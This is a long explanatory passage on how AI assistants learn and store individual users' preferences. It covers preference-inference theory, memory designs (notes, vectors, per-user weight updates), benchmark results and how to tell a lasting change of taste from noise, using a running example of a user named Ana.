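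Bose and colleagues scored each method on a scale from 0 for a generic response to 100 for a response based on the user's full profile. The prior alone, meaning the average preferences for the task, scored between 72 and 82 without any questions. Five well-chosen questions added only about five points. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask its own questions scored below the prior alone on three of the four sets of tasks. Such averages work well when most people have similar preferences, and would work much less well if users were split evenly between preferring cats and preferring dogs.

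In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) tested a prior that the system has to build as it goes along. Simulated students arrived one after another, and each asked 24 questions. For every question, the student saw answers in two of six teaching styles and picked one. Puech and colleagues measured how far the two answers fell short of the best two available for that student. Learning from earlier students reduced this shortfall by 23% to 26% compared with learning about each student from scratch, and the benefit grew as more students arrived. Looking ahead to choose more informative pairs made no clear difference.

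When users had nothing in common, relying on a prior increased the shortfall by 13%. To prevent this, the system uses the prior only if the prior has predicted earlier students' choices better than learning from scratch did. With this check, the harm disappeared. It also mattered that the prior described how much students differ, as well as their average. In one of the three test groups, two methods that learned only an average from earlier students did worse than learning from scratch.

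Five to twenty answers from a simulated user are usually enough to be useful, but there is less evidence on real people. A fixed number of questions may be the wrong target, since some people are easier to learn about than others. *VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring people's values from survey answers, stops asking when the best remaining question is expected to add only a small fraction of what the best first question was expected to.

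None of this corrects a bias that users share. If most people approve of agreeable comments, a prior built from their approvals starts the assistant closer to the wrong conclusion about Ana. Puech and colleagues note that the teaching style a student prefers may not be the one that helps them learn.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

It might seem that an assistant could discover Ana's bias by observing her in enough different situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone is not enough. They describe a person with two unknowns. One is a reward function R, which gives the value of each outcome to that person. The other is a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's habits, errors and biases. Together they produce a policy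 π, the full description of what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the person values. They also assume that the observer knows everything the person would do in any situation, so watching for longer cannot help.

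Ana's approvals fit at least three explanations. She may want agreeable comments and say so, she may want criticism but be swayed by praise, or she may click on things out of habit and not care either way. If the assistant assumes nothing about her planner, it can't rule any of these out. It also has no safe choice, because whatever it does, some reward function consistent with everything it has seen would make that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

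When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that the simplest explanations of a person include absurd ones. One is that the person values nothing and acts by rote. Another is that they are perfectly rational and value doing exactly what they do at each moment. A third is that they hate everything they do and always choose the worst option. Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Any other explanation must also reproduce that behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter.

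Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't even settle whether they like or dislike a thing. If we reverse all the person's values in any explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think, from the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confident manner as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. The call fits both explanations, although they give her opposite goals.

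Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that any sensible account of a human being is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify many biases in detail. The results also require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. The reversal of values doesn't depend on the conjecture.

According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), the economists Kőszegi and Rabin took a more optimistic view in 2008, arguing that people's mistakes are systematic and that behaviour can reveal them. Their view is compatible with the theorem if we assume something about what people want. For example, a losing bet on a coin toss reveals a mistaken belief about coins only if the person was trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People often agree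 when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions without having learned them from observation alone.

### Which assumptions would help with Ana?

The most common assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry formula, is that people's errors are random. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this assumption can be wrong in many ways and still work, whereas the assumption that people always choose optimally fails if it is wrong at all. But Ana's error is not random, and assuming that it was led to odds of 3,300 to 1 for the wrong conclusion.

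In general, how far a wrong model of behaviour distorts the inferred values depends on the kind of error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors about what someone values. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases with arbitrarily large effects, but they add that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred values grows only in proportion to the error in the model. If they are right, even a rough account of Ana's bias would be useful.

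The assistant also has to know what Ana was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who had no way to judge the cheaper of two products on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. At worst, such a mistake moves the system strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants. If every critical comment Ana has seen was careless, her approval of agreeable ones shows little about whether she wants good criticism.

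Another option is to assume that Ana learns from experience, so that her mistakes become rare over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that we can then learn a person's favourite option in each situation, but in general nothing about how they rank the others. The assumption would help with Ana only if she finds out which comments served her well and changes what she approves of as a result.

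The assistant could instead assume a particular bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) replaces the usual fixed setting for how reliable people's choices are with one that allows for bias, and finds that this helps even when the system detects bias imperfectly. If the assistant lowered the likelihood ratio for Ana's approvals of agreeable comments from 1.5 to 1.1, and did the same for her disapprovals, 100 exchanges would give odds of about 7 to 1 instead of 3,300 to 1. Those odds still favor the wrong conclusion, but later evidence could easily overturn it. However, someone has to decide beforehand which approvals to distrust.

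Experiments can replace some assumptions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users whose expectations affect how they experience results, so that they discount bad results from something they already believe in. A system can tell these users from unbiased ones by giving them a run of worthless results and watching how they respond. If the bias is fixed and doesn't depend on the user's beliefs, the system may be unable to tell biased users from unbiased ones by their actions alone. A constant fondness for praise is closer to this second case, so such experiments may not reveal what Ana wants.

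That leaves Ana's own account. *Normative assumptions*, an essay that builds on the theorem, considers assuming that people's expressions of regret are accurate, or more broadly that people mean what they say about their values. This would distinguish an Ana who wants praise from one who is merely swayed by it. People sometimes lie or leave things out, as the essay notes, and what they say is itself behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. But the assumption can be imperfect and still useful. If what Ana says after seeing how an essay fared is right 80% of the time, each remark has a likelihood ratio of 4. Six independent remarks that she wanted more criticism would then outweigh all 100 exchanges, even if the assistant kept taking her approvals at face value.

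## How systems store and apply what they have learned

To use in June what it learned about Ana in January, the assistant has to store that knowledge somewhere. A language model doesn't do this by itself. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, are set in training and normally stay the same for all users and conversations. Beyond those weights, the model can use only what is in its context window, the text it can read at one time, and that window is almost empty when a new session starts. Developers therefore have to add a user model, stored as written notes, a vector or changes to the weights.

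Notes are sentences, such as "Ana wants short comments on wording and long ones on structure", that the system adds to the context window when a session starts. A vector is a list of numbers that represents Ana's tastes along several dimensions, like the weights for brevity and warmth in the previous section. To store her tastes in the model's weights, a developer trains a copy of the model on her reactions until it writes short comments on wording without a note in the context window.

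| | Written notes | Vectors | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can express | Anything that fits in a sentence, including conditions and exceptions | How far the user leans along dimensions the system already has | Habits of writing, including ones that are hard to put into words |
| How fast they update | After one clear remark | Slightly, after each exchange | Substantially after about fifty exchanges in one test |
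| What they cost | Extra text for the model to read each time | Very little storage or computing | Training, and separate weights for each user |
| Can the user read and correct them? | Yes, if the product shows them | Not directly | No, except by reacting differently in future |

Many systems combine these forms. For example, a vector can select which notes the model reads, and a developer can train a model to follow notes more closely. In most of the experiments below, storing a preference was easier than getting the model to act on it.

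### Notes written after each session

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether notes make an assistant more useful over time. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays 100 users. Each has a persona and three preferences for the assistant's behavior, such as answers of at most three sentences, an outline before every explanation, or no pleasantries. Each user brings the assistant 20 problems from each of five question sets, one problem per session. Two of the sets cover mathematics, and the others cover logic, general knowledge and medicine.

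Only the user can see the problem, so the assistant has to ask about it. The user keeps a draft answer and improves it whenever a response is helpful and respects all three preferences. If a response breaks a preference, the user objects and leaves the draft unchanged. The session ends when the user is satisfied or after ten rounds. Mehri and colleagues record whether the final draft is correct, how often the user objected, and how many messages the session took.

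After each session, the assistant rereads the conversation and its existing notes. Its instructions are to find where the user asked for a change, work out what would have satisfied them, and rewrite the notes without losing useful information or inventing preferences. This step is called reflection. At the start of the next session, the system gives the assistant the complete notes. Before each response, it also uses a language model to select the notes relevant to the current request and shows them to the assistant again.

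The notes also raised the share of correct answers when Llama-3.3-70B was the assistant, from 41.8% to 46.4%. Objections fell from 2.98 to 1.96 per session, and sessions went from 16.0 to 14.5 messages. Objections fell fastest over the first five sessions.

A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did slightly worse with notes than without them, at 35.2% correct compared with 36.2%. Mehri and colleagues then trained it to write better notes. A second model compared each set of notes with the messages in which the user had objected, and gave a higher reward if the notes covered every objection and added nothing false. After this training, the small model reached 39.6% and objections fell from 2.67 to 2.01 per session, so its original notes had evidently been too poor to help.

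The content of the notes also matters. Mem0, an existing memory system, raised Llama's success only to 43.3%. It tended to store facts from the conversation, such as a point about communicating with parents from one of the assistant's answers. The reflections instead recorded how the user liked to receive help, for instance in a narrative style with several possible approaches.

On the medical questions, summary notes raised the assistant's success rate from 45.8% to 50.0%, while the full conversation history, which omits nothing, lowered it to 44.1%. With the full history, the assistant often lost track of the conversation and gave meaningless replies. Twenty sessions came to about 21,700 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, whereas the notes averaged 216. These results come from Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, so newer models may cope better with long histories.

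### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Mehri and colleagues also tested an assistant that was given the user's three preferences at the start, in the same words the simulated user received. Averaged over the five sets of questions, it got 46.3% of answers right, about the same as the assistant that had to learn the preferences from scratch. They had expected its score to be an upper limit. They suggest that the learning assistant's notes made up for its initial lack of information by adding practical detail, such as when a preference applies and what satisfies it.

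The assistant with the full list drew fewer objections, 1.6 per session compared with 1.96. But it had nothing left to learn about the user, so those 1.6 objections came from failing to act on what it knew. Simulated users with no preferences got 62.3% of answers right. Adding preferences lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and notes recovered fewer than 5 of them.

The rules of the test account for part of that loss. If a simulated user wants three sentences and the assistant gives a correct solution in five, the user learns nothing from it. Mehri and colleagues chose this rule to isolate how well the assistant follows preferences, and they acknowledge that real people may still learn from a response they dislike. The success rate therefore partly measures compliance with preferences. The rule also excludes Ana's situation, because a simulated user can never benefit from a comment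 that goes against their stated preferences.

The researchers then recruited 19 volunteers with backgrounds in computer science and electrical engineering. Each completed three sessions with notes and three without on coding problems, then did the same on a mixture of writing, mathematics and coding. By the third coding session, the median conversation took 6 turns with notes and 10 without. In the mixed sessions, the medians were 4 and 8.

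Between the first and third coding sessions, satisfaction rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 when the assistant kept notes and fell from 3.8 to 2.6 when it didn't. The fall accounts for most of the final gap, and probably happened because people had to keep repeating themselves.

The volunteers were told what to prefer, although they could add preferences of their own. The study therefore shows mainly that the assistant could remember requests, and provides little evidence about whether it could discover unstated preferences. Each person's sessions took about an hour and a half in total. Some volunteers found that restating a preference worked better than relying on the notes, and some felt that the assistant was less personal when the tasks varied.

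### How ChatGPT's memory changed

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a redesign in June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory has moved from notes that users request to notes that the system writes on its own. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, which ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Someone like Ana, who has never stated what kind of comments she wants, would have left few such notes. The notes also went out of date, because nothing revised them when the trip was over.

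In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through a user's past chats and writes notes without being asked. At first it supplemented the saved memories, because it wasn't good enough to work alone. The 2026 version relies on dreaming and also revises notes as time passes, for example by changing a note about a planned trip to Singapore to describe a past one. Preferences can also become outdated, but the date alone doesn't show when they have.

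OpenAI compared how well the 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems recall facts about the user, follow preferences and account for the passage of time, and it reports improvement on all three. In one test of preferences, a user who has mentioned being vegetarian asks for meal ideas, and the suggested meals should contain no meat. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to run the system for free users to about a fifth of its earlier level, which made it practical to offer them dreaming.

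In these examples, the user has already given the relevant information, and a grader can easily check whether the response uses it. Success on them doesn't show that ChatGPT could infer Ana's wish for criticism from forty ambiguous reactions, or that people are better off when ChatGPT applies their preferences.

Users can open a summary of what dreaming has produced, correct it, add to it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. The main practical advantage of notes is that users can read and correct them directly. If Ana finds "prefers encouragement" in her summary, she can delete it in a few seconds. If the preference were stored in a vector or altered weights, she would first have to work out from the responses that something was wrong. However, the summary gives only the highlights. A later section discusses how much of the rest users should be able to see.

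### Vectors that choose among notes

As notes accumulate, the system has to select which ones to give the model. Hao and colleagues studied this with a harder version of the same test, in which 60 simulated users had an average of 43 preferences each. Most preferences were conditional, such as seeing every step when solving algebra. Their system, VARS, selects notes using the long-term and short-term vector estimates described in the previous section.

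A small language model first reads the latest messages and writes down any preference it finds as a card with a condition and an action. It catches 97.5% of preferences, but only 37.7% of what it writes down is a real preference, so the later steps have to filter heavily. Rules that always apply go straight into the assistant's instructions, up to a limit of ten. For the rest, the system searches for cards related to the current request and scores them:

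score of a card = relevance to the request + z · v

Here v is a list of 256 numbers describing the card, and z is a weighted sum of the user's long-term and short-term vectors. The dot means the system multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results.

Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of 256, and Ana's is (0.5, 0). A card about pointing out gaps in an argument has a relevance of -0.5 and a vector of (0.6, 0.1). A card about starting with strengths has a relevance of -0.4 and a vector of (0.1, 0.7). On relevance alone, the card about strengths would come first. Ana's vector adds 0.30 to the card about gaps and 0.05 to the one about strengths, which brings their totals to -0.20 and -0.35, so the card about gaps comes first.

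The vectors change after every exchange, according to how the user reacts:

change in the vector = step size × g × (r - b) × (v_used - v_expected)

The reward r runs from -1 to 1 and comes mostly from keywords in the user's next message. "Incorrect" and "redo" lower it, and "thanks" and "continue" raise it. The baseline b is this user's average reward so far, so only an unusually good or bad reaction has much effect. The last bracket compares the cards the system used with the average it would expect to use. A good reaction therefore moves the vector towards the cards just used, and a bad one moves it away.

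The factor g, between 0 and 1, estimates how far the choice of cards was responsible for the user's reaction. If the user complains although the model had a relevant card, the model probably failed to use it, so g is only 0.2. If the user complains and the system had found no relevant card, g is 0.9. Suppose Ana's baseline is 0.2. With a relevant card in use, a reward of 1 has a g of 0.6 and gives 0.6 × (1 - 0.2) = 0.48, while a reward of -1 has a g of 0.2 and gives 0.2 × (-1 - 0.2) = -0.24. When Hao and colleagues removed g, the vectors grew out of control and drifted in the wrong direction.

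They ran 60 sessions for each user, on mathematics and coding tasks, with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant:

| Method | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | Tokens typed by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Notes from reflection | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Full history | 52.4% | 31.4% | 213.7 |
| Cards chosen without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
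| All cards at once | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

Three of the five methods with memory solved fewer tasks than the assistant without any. The method that showed the model every stored preference solved the fewest. Hao and colleagues found that too many preferences made the assistant hedge and lose focus. VARS avoided this, but it solved only about one more task in a hundred than the assistant without memory. Its clearer benefit was that users typed 17% less.

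VARS's lead over notes from reflection is less certain. The difference in tasks solved could easily be due to chance. The difference in sessions that ran out of turns was barely significant (p = 0.046) in a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test would normally double the p-value to 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reduction in typing would still be significant in a two-sided test.

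It's also unclear how much the vectors captured about each person. If they reflect taste, users with similar preferences should have similar vectors, but the correlation between preference similarity and vector similarity was only 0.04 across all pairs of users. The pattern was clearer when Hao and colleagues compared the most similar quarter of pairs with the least similar quarter. The long-term vectors also stayed very short, averaging 0.0033 in length after 60 sessions. Unless the system gives them a large weight, they could have changed the order of the cards only when the scores were nearly tied.

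Users can read the cards in VARS but not its vectors. Ana could delete a card about praise, but she couldn't tell from 256 numbers that the system now favours such cards because she tends to write "thanks" after kind comments.

### Training a model to use a description of the user

Notes about a user help less if the model hasn't learned to use them. Jin and colleagues tested this on 100 WildChat users. They kept each person's last five conversations for testing and gave models a persona, a written summary of the earlier ones. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether the model's response or ChatGPT's original one suited the person better. Adding the persona barely changed how often Llama-3.1-8B won, from 38.2% of comparisons to 39.8%.

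Reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) trains the model on pairs of responses, with the user's persona included as context. When a user objects to a response, the model uses the objection to rewrite it, and training treats the rewrite as the better of the two. For requests that drew no objection, the model generates 64 responses. A reward model scores them, also using the persona, and training pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

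RLHI learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts the language model directly and keeps the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(better response wins) = 1/(1 + exp(-β(d_better - d_worse)))

Each response has a value d, which replaces the reward model's score. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began, given the same conversation and persona. The constant β sets how strongly differences in d affect the probability that the better response is preferred. Before training, d is zero for both responses, so this probability is one half. If training doubles the likelihood of the better response and halves that of the worse one, their d values differ by 1.39, and with β set to 1 the probability rises to 0.8. Because the likelihood of a response depends on the persona, the model can learn to make long comments more likely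 for one user and less likely for another.

After training on rewrites, the model won 54.6% of comparisons on personalisation without a persona and 62.5% with one, so the persona added about 8 points, up from less than 2 before training. After training on scores from the reward model, it won 61.0% without a persona and 62.3% with one. When the reward model ignored the persona, these fell to 52.7% and 54.2%, so much of the improvement came from general quality and the rest from attention to the individual. Using the persona made the model slightly worse at following instructions. Ten human judges preferred responses from the two versions of RLHI to those of the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

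These judges were not the WildChat users themselves. The automatic judge also worked from its own summary of each user's history, so a model could do well by matching that summary even where the summary was wrong about the user.

Jin and colleagues had to filter the data heavily. Training on rewrites raised the overall score in the user-based evaluation by 23.4 points when reward models filtered the data, but by only 2.5 points without that filtering. The researchers count feedback that departs from common expectations as one kind of noise. Filtering out such feedback makes sense for harmful requests, but it may also remove some unusual tastes that a personalised assistant ought to learn.

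RLHI updates the model's weights once for all users, and only the persona differs between them. Training on data from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. A model apparently learns to follow descriptions of users by seeing many different ones.

In RLHI, a language model writes the persona from a fixed prompt, and nothing checks whether it picked out the right details. Nam and colleagues, who ran the test with dog and cat lovers, train the summariser as well. Their method, PLUS, gives the reward model a summary z of the user along with each response, so the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula become personal:

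P(a preferred to b, given z) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(a, z) - r(b, z))))

The project page *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)* describes a summariser and a reward model that train each other. The summariser writes a summary of a user, the reward model uses it to predict the user's choices, and the summariser learns from how good the predictions are. The reward model then trains on the new summaries. If a note that Ana skips long paragraphs helps to predict her choices, the summariser learns to include such details, and it learns to leave out her hometown if that doesn't help.

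Nam and colleagues report that the reward model was 11% to 77% more accurate than a standard one. With new users and topics, PLUS improved on the best earlier personalised method by 25%. The summaries also work with models that the researchers can't retrain. When they gave GPT-4o the summaries, its responses won 72% of comparisons with its ordinary ones. These gains are relative and vary widely between datasets, and on PRISM personalisation brought only a small gain.

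Ana could read a PLUS summary and correct it, as she could with other notes. But the training rewards summaries that predict her choices, whether or not she would endorse those choices on reflection.

### Changing the weights for one person

Notes and personas can contain only what someone has put into words. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method that uses a user's next message to update the model's weights directly. A language model often gives a better response after reading the user's reaction. The method, a form of self-distillation, trains the model to respond from the start as it would have after reading that reaction.

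The model first answers in the ordinary way. When the user's next message arrives, the system shows the model the original request again, together with that message. It doesn't ask for a new answer. It computes how likely each token of the old answer would have been, and compares this with the original likelihood:

A_i = log(π(y_i | x, o, y_<i)/π(y_i | x, y_<i))

Here y_i is one token of the answer, y_<i is the part of the answer before it, x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, and π is the probability the model assigns. Training makes the token more likely in similar conversations if A_i is positive and less likely if A_i is negative.

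Suppose the model drafts an email for Ana that begins with "Hey", a word it gave a probability of 0.3. She asks for a formal tone. Given her request, the probability of "Hey" falls to 0.03, so A_i is log(0.1), or about -2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If another word's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, its A_i is about 0.7, and training makes that word more likely. If Ana instead asks a question about arithmetic, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing. A change of topic therefore often has little effect on training, even if nobody labels it.

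To test personalisation, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on messages from a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries of online posts, written for beginners. After 50 interactions, its summaries beat those of the untrained model in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. The trained model matched or exceeded a model that had the user's full profile in its instructions, so some of what it learned in its weights may be hard to put into instructions.

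In another test, a single model learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. It could also reverse a preference when the simulated user's taste flipped.

Language models played the users in these tests and also judged the results, so the speed of learning may not carry over to people. A simulated user comments on every response, while most real users continue without commenting. Ana sends only about forty drafts in six months, so she would hardly reach 50 interactions by the end of June unless she reacted several times to each comment.

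The method can also use real conversations to improve a model for all users. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for feedback. The model improved on every main benchmark, and its score on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations, the AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7%, and performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly.

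Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model interprets them, the logarithm for a whole response equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. Training then implicitly maximises what the user values. This holds for Ana only if her next message reflects what she values, and her thanks in March may not have.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour over time, because the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to do this. If a system stores what it learns as notes, a developer can at least look for a suspicious entry. If it changes the model's weights instead, the effect of one message is spread over billions of numbers, and a user can't find or delete it.

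Storing a separate copy of the model for each user would also take a lot of space. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes 8 gigabytes per user. Training a small add-on instead of the whole model greatly reduces the storage needed, but the system still has to run training for every user.

### Following preferences across a long history

Outside a laboratory, users' preferences are scattered through conversations about other things. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models find and follow such preferences. Its benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. Ten of the 13 appear in the user's conversations, and the other three follow from those ten. In the easiest version, the user states the preference directly. In other versions, the user mentions it in the middle of a longer conversation, or only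 hints at it through a metaphor or a rhetorical question. In the hardest version, the user describes good and bad experiences over several sessions but never states the preference behind them. Unrelated conversations lengthen the history to as many as 247,000 tokens.

At the end, the user asks for advice on something the preference affects. A judge model scores the answer from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini clearly did best, but their scores fell as preferences became less explicit and the history grew longer. When the total length was held at 142,000 tokens, they did worse if the unrelated conversations came after the last sign of the preference. Some other models' scores fell less, probably because those models rarely used the preferences in the first place.

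Finding and using evidence of what suits a user seems to be harder for models than interpreting it. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was given only the sessions with the relevant experiences, it correctly classified 95% of suggestions as suitable or unsuitable. Given a history of about 37,000 tokens, GPT-5 mini classified about 82% correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The two tests used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

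Adding one sentence that told the model to recall the user's preferences helped considerably. As long as the model could still search its whole history, this worked about as well as giving it worked examples or retrieving the five most relevant earlier exchanges. Retrieval worked best for histories too long to search this way. The benefit of the reminder shows that models often have the information but don't use it when writing freely. The newest model Guo and colleagues tested was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, so current models may need less prompting.

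Notes worked better than retrieved exchanges when preferences were implicit. In a small comparison with one model, Guo and colleagues replaced the retrieved exchanges with summaries from Mem0. For preferences spread over several experiences, awareness was 4.29 with Mem0 and 3.70 with retrieval. For directly stated preferences, it was almost the same, at 4.48 with Mem0 and 4.45 with retrieval. Retrieval finds earlier messages that resemble the current question, and a story about a disappointing hotel may not resemble a request for travel plans. A system that writes notes can infer the preference when the user tells the story and store it.

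The test format also affects how well models score. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the right answer out of four 56% of the time without seeing any of the user's history, compared with 25% expected by chance. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong answers often include it, so the right one stands out. When the model had to judge a single suggestion, it scored 55% without the history, close to the 50% expected by chance. High scores on multiple-choice memory tests may therefore partly reflect good guessing.

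Models were worst at extending a preference to a new area. Someone who buys cosmetics not tested on animals, out of concern for animals and the environment, may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. Models made such connections less often than they followed preferences from the history, and this was still true of the GPT-5 models even with the reminder. It is hard to know how far an assistant should extend what it learns. If it never applies what it learns from Ana's essays to other writing, she has to start again with her first job application, but if it applies those lessons too widely, it may point out the weaknesses in a letter of condolence.

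## Telling a change of taste from a passing mood

From January to March, Ana keeps shortening long comments, so the assistant stores a note that she likes short ones. In April she complains that a comment is too brief. Her complaint has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different change to the user model.

| Explanation | What the assistant would probably see next | What to do with the note |
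|---|---|---|
| Noise: she was in a passing mood or replied carelessly | She goes back to accepting short comments, even on similar drafts | Keep it |
| A different context: she wants more detail on this kind of draft | She complains again about similar drafts but not about others | Narrow it, for example to comments on wording |
| Preference drift: she used to prefer short comments and no longer does | She finds short comments too brief on all kinds of drafts, for weeks | Replace it |
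| A newly formed taste: she had no view on detailed comments until she received a good one | She starts asking for detail after that comment, and says she would have liked it earlier too | Add a second note and keep the first for the kind of long comment she rejected |

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, use a formula from personality psychology that covers the first three explanations:

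behaviour = stable level + response to the situation + noise

Preference drift changes the stable level, a different context changes the middle term, and noise changes only the last term. The assistant can't tell from one complaint which term changed. Harry and Feng also stress that people respond differently to the same situation. A deadline may make Ana want fewer words and another writer want more guidance, so the assistant needs to see Ana herself in similar situations more than once.

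Drift and a newly formed taste are harder to tell apart, because both last. In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, invented users form their preferences through an experience and may be willing to try anything beforehand. If every long comment Ana received before April was padded, she showed only that she disliked padding when she cut them down. The assistant could show her a detailed comment on a draft from February and ask whether she would have wanted it then. If she says yes, her taste is probably new, though people don't always remember their old tastes accurately.

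### How common are real changes?

People often contradict themselves even when their taste hasn't changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each choice independently matches a person's settled taste with probability p, the two choices agree with probability p² + (1 - p)². Agreement of 68% gives p = 0.8, so about one choice in five would go against the person's taste.

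Context may matter even more. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) estimated 26 traits, values and attitudes for each of 1,667 Reddit users from three posts, each in a different community. Differences between one person's posts accounted for 72% to 74% of the variation, and stable differences between people accounted for the rest. The first figure includes measurement error, which could be large, since their two scoring methods had an average correlation of only 0.06 on any single trait. The study also measured how people come across in writing, not which responses they want. Still, it gives some reason to check the context before concluding that Ana has changed. This is often impossible because memory systems frequently drop the context of a preference and store it as a general rule (*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, 2026).

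*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured real changes in preferences by surveying 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again at the next survey. In 17.5% of the 470 cases where the plan went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure was 69.6% when a one-point movement was enough, so small changes are much more common than large ones. Even some of the large ones may be noise, because the calculation doesn't subtract the movement that would have happened without the event.

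Lasting changes also don't always go in one direction. *MEMOIR* (2026) groups Amazon reviewers by how much their tastes drift. Half fall in the middle group, and the paper suggests, without testing it, that their tastes tend to go back and forth.

Li and colleagues then tested whether language models notice such changes. Their simulated users mention a life event that changes a preference, such as becoming a chief executive, but don't state the new preference. The model later chooses among five replies, one of which often fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. When models were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if errors were evenly spread. Their accuracy was also 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both differences are small, and the models did badly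 on both kinds of question, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

In a follow-up on 200 questions, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, received only the relevant conversations and scored 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. Both models could use a new preference when it was stated but often failed to infer it.

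An assistant that learned to expect a change after every life event would make the opposite mistake. In the benchmark, 59% of the questions involve a changed preference, but only 17.5% of the events in the human study came with large shifts. If Ana mentions that she has started a master's degree, the assistant has a good reason to ask about her comments but not to rewrite its notes.

### How fast should old evidence fade?

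If the assistant can't identify the explanation, it can let old evidence fade as new evidence arrives. An exponential moving average does this with one line of arithmetic:

new estimate = (1 - α) × old estimate + α × newest observation

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest observation counts. Each new observation multiplies the influence of earlier ones by 1 - α, so an observation's influence halves after ln(0.5)/ln(1 - α) more observations. That is about 6.6 observations when α is 0.1 and about 1.9 when α is 0.3.

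Each of Ana's reactions counts as 1 if it favours long comments and 0 if it favours short ones. If four in five reactions match her taste, the estimate stays near 0.2 while she prefers short comments and moves towards 0.8 if she changes her mind. If the assistant switches to long comments when the estimate passes 0.5, it takes about seven drafts to respond to a real change with α at 0.1, and two with α at 0.3. At Ana's rate of forty drafts in six months, she would get unwelcome comments for about a month at the lower α and about nine days at the higher one.

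No choice of α gives both speed and stability, because a faster average also reacts more to stray complaints. Two in a row would raise the faster average from 0.2 to 0.61, and the assistant would switch although her taste had not changed. The slower average would reach only 0.35. When her taste is stable, the slower average is about as steady as a plain average of 19 reactions, and the faster one is about as steady as a plain average of 6.

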